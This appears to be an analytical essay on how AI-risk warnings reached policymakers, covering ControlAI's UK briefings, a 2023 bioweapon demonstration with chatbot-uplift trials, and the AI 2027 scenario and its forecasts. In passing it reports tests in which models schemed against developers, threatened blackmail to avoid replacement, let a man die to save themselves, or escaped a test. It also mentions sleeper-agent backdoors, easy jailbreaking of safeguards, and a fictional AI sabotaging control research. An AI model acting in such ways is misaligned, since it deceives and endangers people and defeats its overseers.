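Lina Khan did give a percentage while she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer regulator. Asked for her p(doom) on a podcast in November 2023, she said perhaps 15%. Two months later the commission opened an inquiry into AI companies, but it concerned their investments and partnerships. The commission's powers don't extend to preventing extinction, so this isn't a fair test of her sincerity, but it does show how little a stated probability commits a policymaker to.

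### Forty-five minutes in Parliament

The fullest record of direct persuasion comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). García Martínez says in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she gave 140 introductory briefings in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the rest. About 42% of the people she met were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords and 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

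ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament and relied on unsolicited messages. Most of those who agreed to meet knew little about AI beyond using ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting a speech.

According to an earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez found that if she simply said AI could cause extinction, the natural reply was "How so?", and that a campaigner lacked the standing to answer convincingly. So she quoted the 2023 statement and handed over the list of signatories. Parliamentarians read through the names, and some remarked that even Bill Gates had signed. She then explained why these people were worried, starting with how developers train AI systems on data instead of writing them line by line, and don't fully understand the result.

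She also brought recent newspaper articles, which people often asked to keep, and a YouGov poll in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. To show what AI could already do, she cited tests by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, in which models schemed against their developers. She was wary of opening with a scenario because a story about AI escaping human control seemed abrupt to people who hadn't yet heard how AI works. Her published talking points don't include a probability of extinction.

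Some parliamentarians suspected that chief executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investors. García Martínez replied that Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that employees had risked millions of dollars in shares to do the same. One staffer said ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. One parliamentarian accepted most of the story but was sure that a company's board would stop any unacceptably dangerous project. Others pointed out that governments hadn't even managed to get suicide videos off the internet.

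Another parliamentarian interrupted to ask for something practical, saying that people could "go home very aware" and still have no idea how to help. After that, García Martínez brought up possible actions earlier in his meetings. The local officials studied by Dodson and colleagues may have had the same trouble with the obesity story.

She mainly asked parliamentarians to sign a statement. It begins by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It then says that specialised AI brings benefits, that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. MPs and staffers who saw a draft warned her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but by May 2025 about a third of the parliamentarians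 she had met had signed it.

### From signatures to a bill

The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and ControlAI passed 100 around the end of 2025. The fullest later count comes from the forum user lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a group that works with ControlAI and declare the conflict of interest. They report 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. That is roughly one parliamentarian in eleven. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still put the number at "more than 125" on 30 July.

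The campaign gained about 100 signatures in its first year, or eight a month, and about 25 in the next five months, or five a month. This slowdown doesn't fit García Martínez's claim that the message is spreading faster and faster, though the claim may be true of speeches and questions in Parliament.

Parliamentary activity followed. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates that raised the threat from superintelligence, one on an international moratorium, and members pressed ministers on whether they would consider a ban. On 18 March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, tabled amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it.

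NC12 would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. It defines an emergency as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. It would also require a report on what might cause such an emergency, including superintelligence. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

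Sobel has also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI wrote. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, punishable by large fines or prison, and would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. It covers systems that could seriously damage Britain's security by getting round or disabling the people in authority. In the Commons, Sobel offered the beginning of a scenario, without odds, describing superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that could seize control of infrastructure.

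Private members' bills such as this one very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. The campaign has won attention and public commitments from backbenchers, and its supporters have written proposals for others to vote on, but it has not yet produced a lasting policy. Ministers hear far more from industry than from the campaign. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI.

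### How much the briefings caused

A third of the people briefed had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2025, and a year later the figure was 48.5%. Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, also says that about one in two UK lawmakers sign after a briefing. These rates are much higher than Zelizer's one co-sponsor for every 20 legislators, but he used a comparison group to subtract those who would have co-sponsored anyway. ControlAI has no such group, and some parliamentarians signed its statement without a meeting.

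The lawmakers who agreed to a meeting were also self-selected. They made up roughly one in nine of the country's parliamentarians, close to the response rates in the American surveys, and probably included many who were already uneasy about AI. Outsiders can check the total number of signatories because signing is public, but the share who signed after a briefing comes from ControlAI's own records.

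lgonza and the co-author compare the campaign with eight others and find it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year, while ControlAI recruited more than 90. They see this as more impressive because superintelligence was a new subject. Novelty may have helped, though. Few parliamentarians had voting records on AI to defend, which is one of the reasons Winett and colleagues gave for legislators resisting the childcare story.

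The statement stayed the same, so something else must explain the rise from a third to nearly a half. Possible causes include improvements in García Martínez's technique, the news about AI and the reassurance of seeing colleagues' names. Some people briefed early may also have taken months to sign. If 48.5% of about 160 meetings led to a signature, those meetings account for about 78 of the 125 signatories. Unless many of the meetings included several parliamentarians, dozens of people signed for some other reason.

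Personal contact probably mattered a lot. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with only five to ten signatures. Three staff members achieved far more by holding meetings. But politicians who accept a meeting are more receptive than those who only receive an email, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of meetings.

It's harder to isolate the effect of the experts' names. García Martínez saw parliamentarians react to the list, and her explanation is plausible, but she used the list routinely, so she has no similar set of meetings without it to compare. The record shows that a warning about extinction can win support without a percentage or a detailed scenario, but it can't show whether adding either would have won more.

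A signature also doesn't show what the signer believes. An MP could sign whether they put the risk of extinction at 0.5% or 50%, or mainly wanted regulation, because the only sentence about extinction reports what other people have said. Ahmed interviewed Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament. Berger fears an existential threat, but she also complains that Britain relies on American and Chinese models and wants heavy investment in British ones. She also mentioned an OpenAI agent's escape from a test that July, which happened too late to be included in any 2025 briefing.

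The 2023 statement shows parliamentarians that eminent people are worried, but it doesn't mention that LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, that superforecasters put it at 0.38%, or that few researchers name it as their greatest worry. García Martínez's published talking points also leave these out. ControlAI could easily ask parliamentarians, before and after a briefing, what they think the median AI researcher's estimate is and how widely researchers' estimates vary. If it also randomly varied the materials and approached parliamentarians in random order, it could learn which part of the briefing persuades them and whether they leave better informed.

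## The 2023 biological weapons demonstration in Washington

ControlAI's briefings relied mostly on the authority of well-known scientists, while Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, used a physical prop. In the spring of 2023 he brought White House officials a small black box of test tubes whose contents could start a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and told them that an AI chatbot had supplied the recipe.

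### A box of test tubes

The main account is Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), published more than a year after the briefing, which covered the ways AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a chemist's blog post, quotes more of the article. Casagrande told a room full of officials that chatbots could help terrorists choose a pathogen and obtain the materials, and that AI would soon help devise worse pathogens. Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude he had been testing, let him share his findings freely. Kevin Esvelt, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), bought the synthetic DNA for him. Nothing in the box could infect anyone without further laboratory work.

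Bloomberg named Claude as the chatbot involved, but according to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Esvelt got the instructions from ChatGPT and packed the box for a colleague to take to the White House.

Casagrande gave better evidence than the box in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December. His team asked the models several dozen questions about every stage of an attack, each at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time. Older versions did much worse, so he expected newer ones to do better. He acknowledged that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to show how much a chatbot would add to a search engine or a library.

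Chemjobber thought Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak and said he could make a virus from that. This is too dismissive, because a steak's DNA doesn't have its letters in the right order to make a virus. But it's fair to complain that officials without scientific training couldn't tell from looking at the tubes how much work remained.

### Did it lead to the executive order?

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the order's biological provisions. The order required developers of very large models to report to the government, with a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological data. It commissioned two studies of how AI might increase biological risks. It also directed the White House science office to write a framework for screening purchases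 of synthetic DNA, and required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that followed it.

Bloomberg's podcast *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* says the demonstration alarmed White House officials and "woke them up" to the danger. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026), by two security specialists, likewise says it sent officials a powerful message. Both accounts of the officials' reactions are secondhand. The New York Times describes the occasion as a meeting on biological risks, so attendees were already paying some attention to the subject.

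The best argument that the demonstration influenced the order is that the order put a DNA rule into a policy on AI. Experts had recommended mandatory screening for nearly two decades without success. The box showed the link between chatbots and mail-order DNA in a way anybody could grasp, and six months later the White House linked them in the order.

But officials were hearing about that connection from other people too. In July 2023, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. RAND (2024) lists his testimony among the sources of concern about AI and biological weapons, along with academic papers and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Amodei's warning probably drew on some of the same research as Casagrande's, since Anthropic had hired Casagrande's firm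 to test its models. If so, officials who heard both may have wrongly thought that each independently confirmed the other. The White House also secured voluntary safety commitments from AI companies that July. Members of Congress cited those commitments in a letter about DNA screening (Office of Rep. Julia Brownley, 2024).

The screening rule had supporters before the demonstration. Williams and Kane (2023) published policy proposals that February in *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*. When the order came out, Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI* attributed the rule to the concerns of scientists and think tanks, and mentioned that researchers had rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus from mail-order DNA. In a 2024 follow-up, CSET reported that specialists credited several years of work by researchers, biosecurity experts and DNA suppliers.

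Officials' later explanations don't settle the matter. Sherwood-Randall (2024), in *Remarks by Dr. Liz Sherwood-Randall, Assistant to the President for Homeland Security*, defended the administration's policies by citing cheaper DNA sequencing, more capable chatbots, the horsepox work and a Japanese cult's failed anthrax attack. She didn't mention the test tubes, possibly because the briefing wasn't yet public. AlterNet quotes Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, discussing the order's long section on biology. He cited the concern that AI outperforms virologists, but the best-known result showing this dates from 2025, so it can't have influenced an order signed in 2023.

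The evidence that the demonstration caused any of these provisions is therefore weak. The demonstration probably caught officials' attention and may have helped those who wanted DNA screening in an AI order, but nothing published shows that the order would have been different without it.

### What survived the repeal

The government carried out several of the biological provisions. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) came out that April. CSET reported that the Department of Homeland Security had delivered its study to the president and that a National Academies committee had begun the other. But as CSET pointed out, the screening rule wouldn't affect a lone attacker who received no federal money, the kind of attacker the demonstration had made officials worry about.

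President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. But an order he signed in May 2025 called for a new DNA screening framework, and his AI Action Plan kept screening as a condition of federal funding. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the new framework was due on 1 August 2025. A year later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that analysts and former experts thought cuts had depleted the government's expertise. The White House had removed all staff from its pandemic preparedness office, which it revived when Ebola spread in Africa, and had closed the National Security Council's health security unit.

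In July 2026, the administration also issued a policy that stops federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy mainly covers federally funded research, not what the public can order by mail. A June executive order on AI deals mostly with cybersecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

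Many, but not all, DNA suppliers screen orders voluntarily. In June 2026 scientists, security experts and the heads of the major AI companies asked Congress to make screening mandatory, as reported in GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The idea of mandatory screening has lasted much better than the 2023 rule, probably because it had so many supporters before the demonstration and has gained more since.

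### Measuring how much chatbots help

None of the officials published a probability in 2023, so their alarm can't be scored for accuracy. Later trials can at least test the claim that alarmed them, that chatbots would help people with little training make a biological weapon.

The first trials were small and involved planning on paper. In one by RAND and Casagrande's firm, some teams had a language model and others had only the internet. Casagrande reported that the teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, but not the scientific side. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* notes that OpenAI found only a marginal advantage for GPT-4 over ordinary internet searches. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reports that by August 2024, experts from OpenAI and RAND were saying that the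 language models of the time, which are now obsolete, didn't increase the risk of somebody creating a biological weapon.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of Active Site's trial, the largest laboratory test. Only nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks, four with language models and five without. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most detailed genetic analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

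Because the trial had so few successes, the success rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. That range includes the 2.25-fold improvement that forecasters had expected.

The researchers also found signs of a modest benefit. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined results across tasks and estimated that models made completing the core sequence 1.32 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

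Models of the same generation helped novices far more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on difficult biology problems as novices with only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with models beat the experts. Casagrande was therefore right that chatbots would soon provide expert knowledge. But in December 2023 he suggested that models capable of truly aiding misuse might be available within a year, and that was too early, at least for novices who have to do the laboratory work themselves.

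### Safeguards on stronger models

AI companies have taken steps to guard against the danger. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections than its earlier models. Zhang and colleagues report that one reason was the company's own trials, in which the model gave novices notable help with acquiring biological weapons. OpenAI and Google told The New York Times that they also keep improving their safeguards, and Google said its newest models refuse some of the more serious requests that earlier ones answered.

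Opus 4 was one of the models available to the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial, with its safety filters switched off, so the filters can't explain why so few people succeeded. The trial was too small to exclude a substantial benefit and didn't test skilled biologists, so it doesn't show that Anthropic overreacted. A company also has to decide on safeguards before anyone can run an eight-week trial of its latest model, and the models available now are much stronger than those from mid-2025.

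However, the safeguards have been easy to get around. Nearly 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite them. In 2026, reporters at The New York Times used a standard trick to make ChatGPT discuss the virus from the White House demonstration. Safeguards may reduce the risk, but officials can't assume they have removed it.

### The probabilities missing from the box

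People who see that somebody could assemble a virus can easily come to believe that somebody will try and succeed. Hiebert wrote that Casagrande had "confirmed" that anyone with an internet connection could now conceivably make a weapon of mass destruction. But an MIT geneticist had bought the DNA, and a biosecurity expert had judged the chatbot's answers. A novice may not know which answers to trust when a model is right only some of the time.

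To estimate the risk, officials would have needed answers to several questions that the demonstration didn't address.

| Question | What the demonstration showed | Later or other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How often will people try? | Nothing | A few dozen fairly small biological attacks worldwide since 1970, according to The New York Times |
| How much does AI add to the internet? | Nothing, as there was no comparison | A large gain on computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues) |
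| Can an attacker get the materials? | An MIT scientist could | Screening is still not universal |
| Can a novice do the laboratory work? | Nothing | About 5% completed the core tasks with models and 7% without (Hong and colleagues) |
| Would a release start an epidemic? | Nothing | None of these trials tested this |

Even the trial covers only part of the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks and didn't ask participants to combine the tasks into a complete project, so success was easier than it would be for an attacker.

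AI could raise the risk more by increasing the number of attempts than by helping each one succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that somebody makes a serious attempt to start an epidemic every three years and each attempt has a 0.9% chance of success. The yearly risk is then 0.3%, the same as the median expert's estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. If AI makes each attempt 1.32 times as likely to succeed, the risk rises to 0.4%. If it also triples the number of attempts, an effect no laboratory trial can measure, the risk rises to about 1.2%.

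Officials still lack a good estimate of how much AI has increased the power of lone attackers. Goldsmith put the question to Biden's former homeland security adviser in an August 2026 interview, *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*. Sherwood-Randall said she didn't think she could quantify it, although she called the risk very serious. Earlier she had said that work which once needed a doctorate and a secret government laboratory could now be done "with a laptop and an AI account". Novices in Active Site's trial had a laptop, an AI account and a laboratory, and nearly all of them failed.

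Experts prepared Casagrande's demonstration, so it is better evidence about experts than about amateurs. He told the Senate forum that a chatbot could help an experienced scientist with parts of an attack that scientific training doesn't cover. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, told The New York Times that he doubted an amateur could build a virus but was concerned about experienced people using AI. Hersman and Nelson think companies and their advisers have focused too much on a lone terrorist with a virus, and neglected states, organised groups and more probable attacks with chemicals or explosives. DNA screening would not stop an attack with explosives.

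## AI 2027, a dated scenario read by the US Vice President

Casagrande's test tubes drew attention to one step in a possible disaster. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit, published AI 2027, a story that went through all the steps and dated them. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In May, US Vice President JD Vance discussed the story in an interview.

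### A story with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) starts in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito but often bungle the job. Co-author Eli Lifland summarises the rest of the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2027 its AI can write nearly all the company's code, and China steals the AI. Over the rest of that year OpenBrain's AI improves itself until it far surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff see signs that it is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

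In the "race" ending, the company presses on because China is only a few months behind. The AI builds successors that share its own goals, strikes a sham peace deal with an equally disloyal Chinese AI and, in 2030, kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design, and the design works.

AI 2027 draws on extrapolated trends, war games and comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

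Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues wrote AI 2027 as a detailed chronology partly because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. Writing out each stage made them notice questions they had missed, and the dated predictions would also let people check later who had been right. Lifland adds that a story feels more real than an abstract argument and that more people will finish it.

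The authors thought the race ending was more likely. They added the other ending to show what success might require and to avoid looking more certain than they were.

Lifland says the team tried to choose the most likely option for the most important points, such as the timing and whether the AI would turn against people. But he recalls giving one detail, the AI's specific goals, perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The whole story is therefore very improbable, and its detail may lead readers into the conjunction fallacy, where they judge a story more likely because it is more specific.

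But a writer who always picks the most likely event will also go wrong. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely version of every month is uneventful, yet the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is about 63%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contained too few surprises, though each one would have given critics an easy target.

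### The most likely year and the median year

The title caused more confusion than anything in the plot. When the authors published AI 2027, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive. They define AGI as AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is the mode of a forecast. The median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the event has happened, can be considerably later, as these invented figures show.

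| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 12% | 15% |
| 2027 | 20% | 35% |
| 2028 | 16% | 51% |
| 2029 | 11% | 62% |
| 2030 | 8% | 70% |
| Later or never | 30% | |

In this forecast, the mode is 2027 and the median is 2028. The forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year for AGI while giving an 80% chance that it arrives in another year or not at all.

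Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing, but it had moved to 2028 by the time they published. Moving the story back a year would have taken a lot of work, so they left it and explained the difference in a footnote. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland's median was 2031.

Few readers distinguished the two. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that several newspapers had compared the old mode with new medians. Some had also attributed to Kokotajlo the results of running the project's new forecasting model with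 Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved back by about two and a half years, to the end of 2030, and Lifland's by about three and a half, to the start of 2035.

Those are still substantial changes, and the authors are partly to blame for the confusion. They put 2027 in the title, and they concede that they didn't display their old medians or their new mode very prominently. An official who read only the headlines would not have known that Kokotajlo still gave AGI roughly a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

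### What Vance took from it

Almost a million people visited the story's website within a few weeks. Lifland says the response was far larger than he expected, at about the 90th percentile of his predictions.

Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and then "we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong).

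According to the critique, this proved that the story had completely failed to make Vance take a pause seriously, and only readers already committed to AI safety would conclude that safety was the most important part of the plot. Defenders of the story thought this was uncharitable. American officials had spent more than a decade treating new technology as a contest with China, so the defenders saw progress in a vice president discussing a pause at all rather than dismissing it at once.

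Vance's worry appears in AI 2027, where the committee in the race ending carries on for that reason. But he seems to have absorbed only half of the scenario's account of the race. He feared that China would control the winning AI, whereas in both endings China's AI is disloyal to China. A government that believed this would have less reason to fear Chinese domination and more to gain from a joint slowdown. The slowdown ending may have obscured this, because in it America pauses briefly, keeps its lead and comes out well.

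The interview is good evidence that the story got Vance's attention, but weak evidence about his beliefs, because nobody recorded what he thought about a pause before he read it and he gave no estimate of the danger. He also did not commit to any policy.

### "The Matrix" in Congress

At a hearing on 25 June 2025, members of Congress reacted much as Vance had. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), shows that Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from the film "The Matrix". He said it showed the last of humankind fighting a rogue AI army, and that this "nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress". He was already working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values, so he was using the film to persuade colleagues and had not been persuaded by it himself.

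Other evidence at the hearing came from laboratories. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a test in which the company's Claude Opus 4 model worked as an assistant at a fictional firm. It had access to emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs it threatened to reveal the affair. Krishnamoorthi raised another test, in which a model let a man die to save itself. Clark confirmed this but stressed that the company had deliberately put its models in extreme situations.

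Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked whether he should be worried about the blackmail. Clark said no, because American companies looked for such behaviour and published what they found, while nobody would hear about it in Chinese models. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said developers could build in a "sleeper agent", which is very hard to detect and seems harmless until a trigger word activates it. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better." No member asked how often the models had behaved this way, or how likely a real loss of control was.

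Dusty Johnson, another Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He immediately added that America had to win, and asked whether it was risky to put data centres abroad. Later he asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, answered "Absolutely", while Clark thought safer products would sell better, as with cars and seat belts.

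The witnesses had encouraged both responses. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told the committee there were two races, one against China for commercial dominance and another of "humanity against time" to avoid losing control of superintelligence. He wanted a classified programme to test for that danger and, if it looked imminent, narrow talks with China. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, asked about something like a Geneva convention for AI. But the committee exists to deal with competition from China, and the hearing's subtitle was "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", so its members were always likely to treat a warning as a reason to race.

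Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, written the same week, judged that the members understood the subject far better than would have been thinkable a few months earlier. Its author hoped the interest would last longer than the 2023 wave of concern, but admitted this might be wishful thinking. Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Nobody at the hearing mentioned *AI 2027*, so it's hard to credit the story with the change in mood. Clark did tell the committee that companies might be able to build "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027.

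### Faults in the timelines model

AI 2027 supported its scenario with forecasting models, which critics soon challenged in detail. One important input was the length of software tasks that AI could complete, as measured by METR. If that length doubles at a steady rate, it grows exponentially. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is "superexponential", and small changes in the assumptions have large effects on the forecast.

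Suppose the first doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete takes five months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times, 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 and so on, add up to 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50 months. In the model, AI can therefore complete tasks of unlimited length within about four years, whether it starts with one-minute or one-hour tasks. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, reaching that point takes 100 months. Lifland agrees that changing this assumption can affect the forecast a lot.

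A pseudonymous writer called titotal wrote the best-known critique of the models. Lifland accepts some of its objections and changed the model in response, but rejects its claim that such forecasts have little value. The authors also maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and challenged others to produce a better forecast. The corrections helped push Lifland's median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025.

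The project's forecasters also disagreed with each other, but the story showed only the faster schedule. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had conceded a more basic weakness. They write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length is enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

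The dates made the scenario testable in a way that a vaguer story would not have been. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had raised that estimate to about 75%.

| Prediction | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
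| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The authors graded their own work, and the results depend on choices an official would struggle to check. For example, a graph published with the story contained an error. Progress on the length of coding tasks ran at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace their model implied. Still, AI 2027 predicted superhuman AI within three years and did fairly well on its first nine months. That is little evidence about its later chapters, which depend on AI speeding up its own development.

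### The date moves later, then earlier

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that events were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", and that he now usually said "around 2030", with lots of uncertainty. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus announced the change in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry and felt he had believed a false story.

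Marcus had criticised the story from the start as "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He argued that events had only a tiny chance of going exactly as it described, which is true of any detailed scenario. His more serious complaint is that the White House took its ideas from podcasts that gave the authors a platform and refused him a rebuttal, and that the country built its AI policy on a myth that suits companies trying to raise money. He offers little evidence that the story itself shaped the policy, beyond saying that its talking points resonated in Washington.

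Marcus was also too sure of the opposite conclusion. He wrote that AGI would not arrive in President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo had moved his median to around 2030, which leaves a sizeable chance that AGI arrives before the term ends.

The forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", the point at which a company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for programming. The biggest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. That milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers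 without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | AGI | End of 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

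The main reason for the November change was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

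To make a new forecast, they kept only the simulated futures in which AI had already accelerated progress by that much. The median date for the superhuman researcher in those futures was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The first method has the advantage of accounting for AI speeding up research, but it relies on a small and unusual share of the model's runs, and the forecasters hadn't yet worked out why the model had missed the speed-up. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned of possible errors.

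Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he argues that people are reading too much into them. The METR report is about AI's effect on AI research, and has no bearing on whether an AI that is superb at such research would soon match top experts in everything else, which may require data that is slow to collect. People with longer timelines usually dispute that step, and the report gives them no reason to accept it.

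*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions, many of them sceptical. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned that AI might take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz presents both Christiano's warning and the new forecast as responses to the METR report, but an official could easily take them as independent confirmation of each other.

### What a moving date does to credibility

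In January, newspapers reported that an expert had pushed back the forecast date for the end of humanity. On 19 November, the trade publication Defense One ran Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) under a headline that superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". A defence official who saw both could reasonably conclude that these forecasters don't know what they are talking about.

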